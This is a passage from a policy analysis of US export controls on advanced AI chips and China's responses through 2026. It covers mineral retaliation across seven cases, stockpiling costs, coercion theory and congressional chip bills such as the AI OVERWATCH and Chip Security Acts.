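BIS filed the rule for public inspection on Monday 16 November, and Beijing responded the next day. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes a MOFCOM spokesperson saying that the rule departed from the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state". The spokesperson said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way". The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China had claimed similar authority over foreign goods in its rare earth announcements of October 2025, which it had since suspended.

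The published terms of the Busan truce do not forbid new American chip controls. MOFCOM was probably relying on what Stan calls an unwritten bargain, under which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. Each government could accuse the other of breaking it, since the Americans were unhappy with the magnet deliveries. The same problem had arisen after the Geneva and Madrid talks.

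Trump reached Shenzhen on 18 November. Xi met him at the airport, breaking almost five decades of precedent, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The rule took effect on the 19th, when the Federal Register published it, and the two leaders talked that afternoon at a state guesthouse. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump.

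Neither leader let the rule spoil the meeting. Trump told Xi that they would "never have a problem" while they were both in charge. Xi said the two countries should manage disagreements they could not immediately resolve, to keep conflicts from escalating. China's account mentions a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI and drug control. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

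Before the talks, Scott Kennedy of CSIS expected the main issue to be the conditions for extending the truce beyond 10 January. He told Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, that the leaders might negotiate up to that date, and that export controls had replaced tariffs as the focus of the dispute. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits in a year. Xi did not gain much on export controls from the Shenzhen summit either, since the rule was still in force when it ended.

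On 24 November, MOFCOM extended China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony into January, three days before the suspension was due to end. Beijing could have let the suspension lapse as retaliation, without announcing a new restriction. Shortly after the extension, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced that it would buy 50 Boeing 737-8 jets, Boeing's largest order from a Chinese airline since 2017. The order helped meet a promise from the May summit.

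### How much computing power is at stake

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. If the United States could close off both, China would lose about 40 percent of the forecast total.

The rule will not remove all of the rented capacity. Some of it runs recommender systems, some contracts are below the threshold, and BIS may license others. Chinese companies could also move work to data centres in the United States, though the US government might close that route too. On the other hand, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by the week of the rule. If the forecast included continued H200 imports, the rented share would now be more than a third.

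Enforcement will matter more than any of these. A Chinese company can rent from a data centre through an intermediary, so BIS covered indirect access and required operators to investigate who ultimately owns their customers. That is hard even for honest companies, as exporters found when they had to trace ownership under the Affiliates Rule.

Delaying the remote-access rule has a different effect than delaying the controls on equipment and memory did. In 2024 Chinese companies stockpiled machines and memory chips before the December rules. They can't store rented computing power, but they can use more of it during the 90-day delay to finish training runs on chips they might lose in February. They keep any models they train in that time.

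### Malaysia, Singapore and the other three

When Washington restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022, it needed the Netherlands and Japan because their companies could supply the same Chinese customers. The five countries in the new rule are mainly buyers of advanced American chips and have no equivalent to sell. The United States could therefore act without their agreement and still expect to reduce the supply. It also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the American control system.

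Malaysia and Singapore tried to show before the rule came out that they were dealing with the problem, but the rule exempted neither country. On 12 November Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips. The next day its trade ministry said the country welcomed investment in data centres but "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". It was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips. Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that were sent to Malaysia and might then have gone elsewhere.

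The rule could do considerable economic harm to Malaysia, which has attracted many of the region's data centres. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), a report from the Korean news site iNews24, cites Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, who expected the restrictions to weaken demand for AI computing in existing and planned data centres in Southeast Asia. He thought Malaysia might suffer most, with some effect on Thailand and Indonesia. The exemption for American companies limits the loss of investment but shifts business towards those companies. News coverage of the rule's first week included no official response from Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil.

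Washington still needs help from these governments, because American agents cannot inspect a data centre in Johor or Jakarta on their own authority. In June 2025 Commerce agents checked Megaspeed's sites together with Singaporean law enforcement. A country that resents the rule could put less effort into such checks rather than defy the rule openly, as France defied Reagan in 1982.

### Why Beijing held back

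A week of restraint by China is weak evidence, since it took almost nine months to restrict any minerals after the October 2022 controls. Analysts have offered several explanations for its response this time, which support different predictions.

Zhou Mi, the Chinese trade researcher who had praised the extension as goodwill, told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient while the United States "tries to decide what they want to do". He said American agencies had "different practices". He also said China's response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies, and that China still had "many options". Beijing's patience fits the way BIS wrote the rule, because nobody will know how much computing power Chinese companies will lose until the agency starts deciding licence applications. If Zhou is right, Beijing's decision may come closer to the February deadline than to the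 summit.

Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thinks Beijing is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce. If so, it extended the mineral suspension because that was part of the bargain with Trump, and the extension did not mean it accepted the rule. China did something similar in June, when it responded to the Pentagon's list of Chinese companies by restricting 10 American firms but left the Busan suspensions in place. By 25 November, however, it had announced no comparable retaliation against the remote-access rule. Zhao's view therefore explains why the minerals kept flowing better than it explains why China did not retaliate in another way.

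Other analysts emphasise Trump himself. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says officials in Beijing blame the restrictions on divisions within his administration, which gives them a reason to protect their relationship with him. "Trump is Xi's best option", she said. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, points to Trump's efforts to get Jensen Huang to return as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang, who had resigned the week before the rule, has long argued for selling chips to China, and Wilder called Trump's support for him "a huge victory" for the Chinese.

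A direct appeal to Trump had worked for ZTE in 2018, but Huang's return explains little about the minerals extension. Wilder thinks China had probably planned the extension before then, and that only the decision to announce it a few days early might have been a message. Trusting Trump was also risky for Beijing, because he had approved action on chips three times that year.

China may only have postponed its retaliation. MOFCOM's threat was conditional, and the ministry has not withdrawn it. Zhao, too, says Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further". China loses little by waiting, because the Busan suspensions come up for renewal in January. Xi also wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, at which he is expected to win a fourth term. That would favour delaying a confrontation but not rule one out.

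These explanations overlap, and the first and last are hard to tell apart from outside. Beijing may also mind the rule less than it says. It had restricted imports of the H200 because it wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and a rule that makes foreign computing power harder to rent also pushes them to do so. This would slow the companies' work. Zhou's remark suggests that Beijing will take their losses into account, but it has already shown that it will accept some of them.

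Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. Garcia Herrero said Xi's officials needed to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team before then. The two sides had more than the remote-access rule to discuss. Greer expected to finish an investigation of Chinese manufacturing overcapacity by the end of the year. It could lead to new tariffs, though people familiar with the plan said total rates would stay within the levels agreed with China. The chip provisions in the defence bill, published on 8 December, could also become the further move Zhao had warned about.

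## What the cases show about retaliation, delay and leverage

The table compares the seven cases. Each lag runs from the American action to the Chinese response named beside it.

| US action | Agreed with anyone? | China's response | Lag | What the two sides traded | Did the control survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE order (2018); Huawei listing (2019) and wider rule (2020) | No | Appeals to Trump; perhaps delays to Qualcomm's merger | 23 days to Xi's call about ZTE | Penalties from ZTE; vague promises on Huawei and farm goods | ZTE's ended after 89 days; Huawei's became stricter |
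| Chip and equipment rule (October 2022) | Not at first; Japan and the Netherlands joined later | Partial ban on Micron; licences for gallium and germanium | Almost 9 months to the mineral licences | Nothing with China | Yes, and BIS tightened it |
| Memory and equipment rule (December 2024) | Partly, after long talks with allies | Ban on three minerals and superhard materials for the United States | 1 day | Nothing at the time | Yes |
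| Guidance on Huawei's chips; letters on software and ethane (May 2025) | No | Legal threats over the guidance; a promise of rare earth licences after the letters | 8 days; about 5 weeks | Letters for rare earth licences | Software and ethane letters lasted 34 and 40 days |
| Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | No | Six announcements, including licences for foreign goods with Chinese rare earths | 10 days | One suspension for another | In force for 42 days, then suspended |
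| Nvidia licences and a pause in new listings (2025–26) | With Nvidia; no published deal with China | Limits on H200 imports | About 1 month | A share of Nvidia's sales; perhaps calmer trade talks | H20 ban lasted 96 days; the best chips remain barred |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | No | Threat of countermeasures | 1 day to the threat; no new control by 25 November | Nothing | Yes, so far |

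### How often China retaliated

The United States imposed new restrictions in six of these cases and mostly loosened restrictions in the Nvidia case. China responded to two of the six with mineral controls in less than two weeks, and to a third after almost nine months. It did not use mineral controls over ZTE and Huawei, and had not used them against the remote-access rule by late November 2026. After the letters of May 2025, China promised to speed up rare earth licences, which was closer to a concession than to retaliation.

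Unilateral chip controls provoked this kind of retaliation about half the time, and the damage was smaller than opponents of the controls suggest. China's December 2024 ban raised prices, but only germanium became scarcer in the United States. The broadest part of China's October 2025 controls never took effect. The Chinese measure that stopped car factories, the April 2025 licensing rule, was a response to tariffs.

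However, a count of visible retaliation leaves out any controls that fear of retaliation prevented. After Busan, the Commerce Department left more than 100 approved listings unpublished. A former official had told The Wire China in 2025 that the administration "won't do much on export controls" until it had settled most of its trade agenda. If China's earlier responses caused that restraint, they achieved more than their effect on mineral prices suggests.

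*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) explains why such cases are easy to miss. A government that would rather concede than suffer a sanction has a reason to concede before the other side imposes it, so most successful coercion should end at the threat stage. A list of controls that governments imposed therefore leaves out many of the successes on both sides.

### Why China's responses grew stronger

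From late 2024, China responded faster and with broader measures. One possible reason is the growing number of American restrictions. CSIS counts an average of 50 Chinese entities added to the US Entity List each year in 2019–2022, and more than five times as many in 2024.

But China kept retaliating after the additions stopped. In June 2026, eight months into the pause, it blacklisted 10 American firms in response to a Pentagon list. In August it tightened export controls on drones and their components, put six American organisations on a countermeasure list and announced a security review of imported printers and copiers. MOFCOM called the August package "overall restrained". According to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026), the ministry was responding to restrictions from the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator. Beijing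 may therefore be responding to measures from every American agency. If so, restraint at BIS alone cannot prevent retaliation.

The breadth of an American rule is a poor predictor of China's response. The October 2022 rule covered all of China and restricted what American citizens could do there, yet China took months to respond. The remote-access rule puts at risk about a third of China's forecast computing power, but by late November China had responded only with a threat.

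Beijing complains most loudly when a restriction follows a deal, as the Affiliates Rule did 15 days after the Madrid talks. The idea that China retaliates because a restriction breaks a deal fits October 2025 well, but not December 2024, when there was no recent deal to break. It also does not fit May 2020, when the United States cut off Huawei's chip supply four months after signing a trade agreement and China did not restrict minerals.

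Tariffs explain the rare earth licensing that China imposed two days after them in April 2025, but not its December 2024 ban, which came before Trump returned to office. By then, though, Trump had won the election and China could expect new tariffs. During the 2018–19 trade war, China responded to tariffs by halting purchases of US farm goods and did not restrict mineral exports.

China's growing legal and administrative power fits the sequence best. China had no modern export control law in 2018, but it passed one in 2020, began licensing minerals in 2023, and wrote rules for foreign-made goods in October 2024. Each of its stronger responses used a power it had recently acquired. But these powers don't explain China's decisions to use them, since it had them all in November 2026 and still extended its mineral suspension. The most likely account is that the new powers determined how fast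 and how broadly China could retaliate, while its other disputes with Washington and what it stood to lose from a broken truce determined whether it did.

### China's restrictions on Japan, 2010 and 2026

China has also cut mineral exports when no American chip rule was involved. On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim. Japan detained the captain and extended the detention on 19 September. Two days later Japanese companies began reporting that rare earth shipments from China had stopped, according to Wang, Cook and Teixeira's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*. Japan released the captain on 25 September.

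China never announced an embargo, and some researchers doubt there was one. China had already cut its export quotas sharply in July, and monthly customs data show no clear fall in trade with Japan. Wang and colleagues reply that the data combine cheap and expensive rare earths, and that monthly totals may not reveal a stoppage of a week or two. They also cite a Japanese government survey in which all 31 firms that traded rare earths reported obstacles. The survey is good evidence of a disruption but weaker evidence that Beijing ordered it, although Japanese officials believed it had.

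It is also hard to say what the stoppage achieved. China was pressing Japan in other ways at the same time, including by detaining four Japanese citizens, so the captain's release cannot be credited to the rare earth stoppage alone. Shipments did not return to normal after his release. *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*, from the French research institute Ifri, reports that the stoppage lasted nearly two months and that China had not repeated it in a later round of the island dispute.

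The 2010 case complicates the explanation based on legal power, because China stopped shipments within days without a modern law. The law later let Beijing restrict exports openly, for as long as it liked, and claim authority over goods made abroad. Wang and colleagues think officials in 2010 seized on an issue that was already under negotiation with Japan. Something similar may have happened in October 2025, when China was already preparing a rare earth regime before the Affiliates Rule gave it an occasion to use it.

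In January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan again. Relations had collapsed after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in November that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China's rare earth shipments to Japan fell steeply, even though the United States was loosening its chip controls in January and had just agreed to license the H200. In *China and Japan aren't talking. Will their rare earth trade go quiet?*, Wong and Jennings describe growing fears of a broader ban.

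The ban of 3 December 2024 came a day after the American rule, so the timing was not a coincidence. But the other episodes show that a government that gives up chip controls to protect its mineral supply may still lose the minerals in a dispute over islands, Taiwan or tariffs.

### What a year of talks costs

The argument for speed rests on stockpiling, and a simple calculation shows when it is strong. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate.

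If a Chinese chipmaker that normally needs 10 machines a month buys 20 a month while several governments spend 12 months negotiating a ban, it ends the year with 240 machines instead of 120. The extra 120 let it keep expanding at its old pace for a year after the ban begins. Under an immediate and complete ban, it would have bought none of the 240.

Suppose the government values the security benefit of keeping out one machine at $50 million. Retaliation would cost its economy $20 billion, and acting alone makes retaliation 30 percentage points more likely than acting by agreement. The expected extra cost of acting alone is 0.3 × $20 billion, or $6 billion. The government should therefore act at once if doing so keeps out more than 120 machines.

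| Share of orders that foreign suppliers fill | Extra risk of retaliation from acting alone | Value of machines kept out | Expected cost of retaliation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 points | $12 billion | $6 billion | Act at once |
| Three quarters | 30 points | $3 billion | $6 billion | Negotiate |
| Three quarters | 10 points | $3 billion | $2 billion | Act at once |
| None | 70 points | $12 billion | $14 billion | Negotiate |

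With the 30-point risk, a negotiated package becomes the better choice when foreign suppliers can fill half the orders. The case for acting alone is therefore stronger for Nvidia's best chips and high-bandwidth memory, which Washington could cut off by itself, than for American chipmaking machines, many of which Dutch and Japanese companies could replace.

The extra risk of retaliation matters just as much, and the cases give little reason to think agreement among allies lowers it. By December 2024, Japan and the Netherlands had their own controls and Washington had consulted them about the new rule, yet China retaliated much faster than it had in 2022. An agreement with China itself would presumably lower the risk, but usually by weakening or postponing the control.

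Nobody has a good figure for the security value of a machine. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* ties the value of controls to how soon AI becomes transformative. A year's delay could matter a great deal if that takes two or three years, but if it takes a decade or more, China will probably have built its own supply by then, and the controls will have hastened the effort. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that better algorithms can produce better models on the same chips, which would also make restricting hardware less valuable.

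The calculation also understates the case for speed in two ways. It assumes the talks succeed, although the talks with Japan and the Netherlands had produced no agreement by October 2022. It also treats a machine as if it lasted only a year, when a factory can use it for much longer.

### How much buyers stockpiled

Actual purchases rose by less than in the illustration. China imported $21.6 billion of chipmaking equipment in the first seven months of 2022, $18 billion in the same months of 2023 and $25.9 billion in the same months of 2024, according to customs figures reported by Mobile World Live, a telecommunications news site. The 2024 figure is 20 percent above the 2022 figure, which amounts to about six weeks of extra purchases over seven months. The House committee's figures for the five largest suppliers show a bigger rise of 66 percent between 2022 and 2024. That would be eight months'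 extra supply in one year, though much of it went to factories for older chips.

The fall in imports in early 2023 complicates the speed argument, because buyers already knew that an allied agreement was coming. Che reported in *Tech war* that some of China's largest chipmakers were scrambling for machines and spare parts that spring, while Japanese suppliers kept filling orders until they knew the new rules. Yet total imports were below the previous year's. American companies could no longer sell some of their equipment, and a weak chip market may have held back other orders.

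The rush is much clearer in imports of specific machines just before controls took effect. China's imports of Japanese equipment grew fastest in July and December 2023, according to DIGITIMES, and Japan's controls took effect on 23 July. In December 2023, the last month before the Netherlands fully applied its controls, China's imports of Dutch lithography machines reached $1.1 billion, almost 1,000 percent more than a year earlier (Taipei Times (2024)). Apricitas' *The US-China Chip War is Escalating* puts lithography imports for the whole year above $7 billion, up more than 270 percent.

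This pattern suggests that the gap between announcing a rule and enforcing it can do as much harm as the talks that precede the rule. Governments can shorten that gap and still negotiate. The Taipei Times reported that ASML cancelled some shipments of its best machines at Washington's request before the Dutch deadline.

### What controls cost American suppliers

The best measurements of the cost of export controls are for the sellers. Economists at the Federal Reserve, including Crosignani and Silva, studied American companies whose Chinese customers were put under export controls. They compared each supplier's share price after the announcement with the price that wider market movements would have predicted. The suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg cites an average loss of $857 million per supplier, which implies roughly 150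 companies.

Suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, even ones that faced no restrictions. But Crosignani and coauthors found no sign that the suppliers replaced them with customers at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers' profits and employment also fell, as did bank lending to them. In a separate study, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that mutual funds with more money in the affected suppliers performed worse and had more volatile returns.

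The controls themselves impose these costs, even if China never retaliates. An agreement with allies would stop a Dutch or Japanese competitor from gaining the Chinese customer, but the American company would still lose it. A fall in share prices measures the losses investors expected and does not measure the security the country gained.

Not every company suffered. The Wire China reports that Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total sales fell from 21 to 13 percent.

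*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, the study's 2024 version, reports no unusual share price movements in the ten days before an announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the listings, so BIS could still surprise the market when it restricted individual companies. It could not do the same with large rules such as the December 2024 package, which newspapers had discussed for months beforehand. The test cannot show whether the Chinese buyers were surprised, and at least one of them, YMTC, had been preparing for a listing for three years.

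A government that imposes controls quickly but processes licences slowly can also hurt its own exporters, even in sales it means to allow. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 56 percent reported average licence reviews of more than 180 days, and 54 percent said the delays had lost them business.

### Leverage and protection

The same export control cannot work well as both leverage and protection. It gives a government leverage only if the other side believes the government will lift it in return for a concession, while protection requires everyone to believe that it will stay.

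Beijing has no reason to offer anything for the removal of a ban on an AI chip if it thinks Washington will keep the ban whatever happens. If it thinks Washington would trade the ban for soybean purchases, it can wait for a good moment to make that deal. That possibility also gives allies reason to worry when Washington asks them to match the ban, because their companies would give up Chinese customers and might later watch American competitors win them back. CSIS writes that allies fear being "left holding the bag", and Chatham House says Washington's reversals make it hard for countries such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan.

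A government could try to keep some controls for protection and others for bargaining, but the other side may not be able to tell them apart. The ethane letters were close to a pure bargaining measure. BIS nevertheless described ethane as a military risk in much the same terms it uses for chips, so Chinese officials had no reliable way to tell which warnings Washington meant. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule made it even harder to tell.

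Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China that controls on AI chips and chipmaking "should not be up for negotiation". If later presidents kept to it, such a rule would put protection ahead of bargaining leverage.

China has a similar difficulty. MOFCOM justified its April 2025 licensing rule on security grounds, then used approvals as a bargaining tool, so American buyers cannot be sure that a promise of licences will last. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026) reports that in the six months after Busan, China's exports of rare earth magnets were higher than in any of the previous four years, but that China divided them unevenly among its trading partners. In November, American officials were still complaining about deliveries, which is consistent with high total exports if American buyers got only a small share.

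### Why rivals concede so little

Drezner (1999) argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* that countries often sanction their rivals but rarely win concessions, and that they seldom sanction allies but gain more when they do. This pattern explains why bargains between the United States and China have been so limited.

*Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner 1998) models sanctions as a game between a sender and a target, in which each government's choices depend on how much conflict it expects in future. A target that expects many more disputes with the sender worries that any concession will strengthen the sender later. It also worries that giving way once will damage its reputation and invite further demands. It will therefore endure a damaging sanction to avoid a concession that would seem minor between friends. The same expectations make the sender keener to impose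 sanctions.

Expecting future disputes can make a target refuse a concession it would otherwise make. If a sanction costs the target $10 billion and the concession costs $6 billion, the target should concede. If it also expects the concession to cost it another $5 billion in future disputes, it should refuse, because conceding would then cost $11 billion. An ally that expects few disputes might put that future cost at $1 billion and concede.

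The cases mostly fit. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to lasting controls within four months of the October 2022 rule, partly because Japan did not want a conflict with the United States. In London and Busan, China mainly agreed to supply things it had recently begun to withhold. Its promise to buy soybeans went further, but it had bought large amounts before the trade war. Washington did much the same when it withdrew new letters and suspended a new rule. ZTE conceded far more than either government, but a company facing closure has to put survival ahead of its reputation in future disputes.

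Delivering concessions gradually is another sensible response to expected conflict. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne that the Chinese had learned not to fulfil a promise all at once: "They'll do it step by step." China can then withhold whatever it has not yet delivered if Washington issues a new control. The Americans can reason the same way, which helps explain why both sides preferred temporary suspensions to permanent repeals.

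Nvidia's licences are the case that Drezner's theory explains least well. The United States loosened controls it had kept for years, with no published Chinese concession in return. But the theory treats each government as a single actor, and lobbying by Nvidia probably explains more of that decision than bargaining with Beijing does.

### Chokepoints and how they wear out

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how global networks give some states leverage over others. Trade and finance tend to concentrate in a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can cut others off from the whole network. Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint effect. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States such authority over factories abroad, and China built its own version with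 the laws and licensing offices it set up after 2020.

Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly, not just a large market share, to have leverage. Fishman's examples are Nvidia, which has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China, which refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths. Even a dominant supplier can find its leverage hard to use. China bought nearly half of American ethane exports, so the U.S. letters restricting those sales hurt American producers. China dominated gallium production, but it banned sales only to the United States, and other countries resold the metal to American buyers.

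*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, models this idea mathematically. In the model, a country's power over an input rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the entire supply. A country that falls from 95 to 85 percent of the market can therefore lose much more than a tenth of its power. Every use of a chokepoint encourages buyers to find other suppliers. An American antimony mine or a Chinese design-software firm can weaken the dominant supplier's threats without replacing it. This favours saving a chokepoint for important disputes, but a country that waits may also lose power, since the other side may already be diversifying.

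*The Great Game* (2026), by the same economists, models the rivalry directly. Two large powers first set restrictions on the inputs they sell each other. Each then threatens to cut off third countries unless they pay or change suppliers. A third country can resist one power more easily if the other sells a good substitute. If Chinese AI is nearly as good as American AI, a threat to withdraw the American product is much weaker. The United States may then gain by refusing to sell China chips, even though its chipmakers lose money, because a weaker Chinese product leaves third countries with a worse alternative. When the two powers' products are not close substitutes, this motive is weak, and both powers do better by trading.

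The model explains why a government might accept the losses that the Federal Reserve economists measured. It is less useful on timing, because both powers in it choose their restrictions simultaneously and only once. Neither can stockpile, retaliate later or break a truce.

### The limits of seven cases

The same administration restricted similar products in October 2022 and December 2024, but China took nine months to respond the first time and a day the second. Any of several changes in between could help explain the difference. By December 2024, China had built a mineral licensing system, newspapers had given it months of warning, BIS had listed hundreds more Chinese companies, and Americans had elected a president who promised tariffs.

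The cases also influenced one another, so the seven provide less evidence than seven independent cases would. Xi's success with ZTE may have encouraged him to appeal to Trump over Huawei, and both governments learned from the 2025 magnet shortage how much leverage rare earths could provide. Four of the cases took place under Trump in less than two years, so a pattern in those years may reflect how he negotiates more than how export controls work in general.

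The length of each lag depends on the starting date. China responded to the December 2024 rule one day after its publication, but about four months after the first press reports that Washington would restrict memory chips. The starting date in the Geneva case is even less certain because each government says it was responding to the other.

Above all, nobody can observe what would have happened under different policies. If Washington had waited for its allies in 2022, China might have bought a year's worth of H100s, or the three governments might have announced a stricter rule together. If BIS had never issued the Affiliates Rule, China might have published its rare earth regime anyway.

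## Proposals for combining quick action with agreement

The cases exposed two weaknesses in American export controls. Allies took so long to agree on rules that Chinese buyers could stock up, and presidents bargained with controls that officials had justified on security grounds. Most reform proposals address one of these problems, and several would worsen the other.

### A list of controls that are not for sale

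Just Security accepts that Washington now bargains with export controls and proposes limits on the practice. The administration would announce which controls are not negotiable and promise allies that it would relax only controls on goods widely available elsewhere. These might include certain machine tools and older civil nuclear items, if buyers can now get them easily even inside China. Allies would then have less reason to fear that Washington might trade away a control after they had adopted it.

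But the goods Washington could most safely offer are worth the least to Beijing. China will not release rare earths in exchange for permission to buy an American machine tool if its own companies make one as good. Just Security claims only modest benefits, namely that some American companies would export more and that the administration could show it had loosened controls without endangering security.

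Beijing and the allies would also have to believe that the administration would keep to its list of protected controls. The administration reversed its H20 ban soon after Kevin Hassett had ruled out negotiating over high-end chips, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule after calling it necessary for national security. A president could rewrite the list before the next summit. Many members of Congress therefore want to put the limits into law.

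### Moving the decision to Congress

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said Trump had "negotiated away our export controls". Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted legislation, rather than talks with China, to set the policy. A White House spokesman replied that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The chip bills had bipartisan support, and Republicans had agreed to attach them to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill.

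Of these proposals, the AI OVERWATCH Act would take the most decisions away from the president. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025 after Trump approved sales of the H200. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it copies the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The Commerce Department would send Congress each proposed licence for an advanced AI chip, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by passing a joint resolution. Mast's committee approved the bill in January 2026. Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026) reported that the White House adviser David Sacks had opposed it, although Mast said the administration had given technical help with the text.

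Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced their own version, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), on 30 April. It would cancel existing licences to sell such chips to China and block new ones until two weeks after Commerce sends Congress a national AI strategy. For each later licence, Commerce would have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" help China's military, even indirectly, and that the sale would not reduce supplies for Americans or the American lead in installed computing power.

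The Senate bill covers chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more and puts those at 21,000 or more in a stricter "restricted" tier. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the restricted tier starts at 4,800. The H200, at about 15,800, would stay in the lower tier, but a new chip with the same performance would be restricted. Nvidia could therefore no longer avoid the restricted tier by designing a new chip for China just below 21,000. The House bill also has a restricted tier. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said it would stop sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

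Congress's power to block a licence is limited, because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The certifications may matter more. No careful official could promise that a large Chinese internet company will never help the military indirectly, so Commerce would have to refuse most applications, though a less careful official might sign anyway.

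To combat smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to reveal illegal diversion, as far as practicable, within a year of becoming law. Commerce could choose software or hardware that checks a chip's location, or periodic audits at the buyer's site. The House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the government's cost at about $12 million through 2031, excluding chipmakers' costs.

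Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits give a buyer time to hide the evidence, and wants random visits like those of nuclear inspectors. Industry groups, by contrast, told Congress in a letter quoted by Roll Call that the bill would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". Their concern has some basis, because China's internet regulator had already questioned Nvidia about whether the H20 could be tracked.

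On 22 April the House committee approved 22 measures. Most were less ambitious than these bills, but some dealt with delays inside the government. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records 44–0 votes for both faster Entity List decisions and faster licensing. A bill to let the State, Defense or Energy departments send proposed rules to a higher interagency board, which would make it harder for Commerce to stall a control that other departments want, passed by only 25–19. Faster listing decisions alone would not have ended the pause after Busan, because Commerce was not publishing names that had already been approved.

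### What is in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so lawmakers often attach measures that might not pass alone. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version of the 2027 bill that the full House had passed by mid-October with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for export controls, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The table compares the earlier bills with Shepardson and Freifeld's description of the 8 December text.

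| Measure | Main purpose | Progress before December | Defence bill, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review licences for advanced chips | House committee approved it in January | Gives Congress power over advanced chip exports |
| Chip Security Act | Detect diverted chips | House committee approved it 42–0 in March | Requires companies to track their chips |
| MATCH Act | Get allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment | House committee approved it 36–8 in April | Softer than the original, but bans the use of US technology in several advanced tools that China can now buy |
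| Remote access | Require licences for renting chips to Chinese companies | House passed a bill; BIS issued a rule in November | Orders Commerce to require licences |

Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months. The House could have voted within days of the text's release, but none of this had become law by 8 December.

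### How a law changes the bargaining

If Congress banned the sale of Blackwell chips to China, Trump could not offer them to Xi. Beijing would therefore have no reason to hold back rare earth magnets in the hope of getting the chips, and allies could match the ban with less fear that Washington would drop it. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule after 42 days by publishing a document, but ending a statutory ban early would take another act of Congress.

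The same rigidity would prevent Washington from trading the ban even for a concession worth more than the ban itself, and Beijing would have less to lose by retaliating. Several analysts thought China held back in November 2026 because it still hoped to reach an understanding with Trump, but he could not offer one on a ban set by statute.

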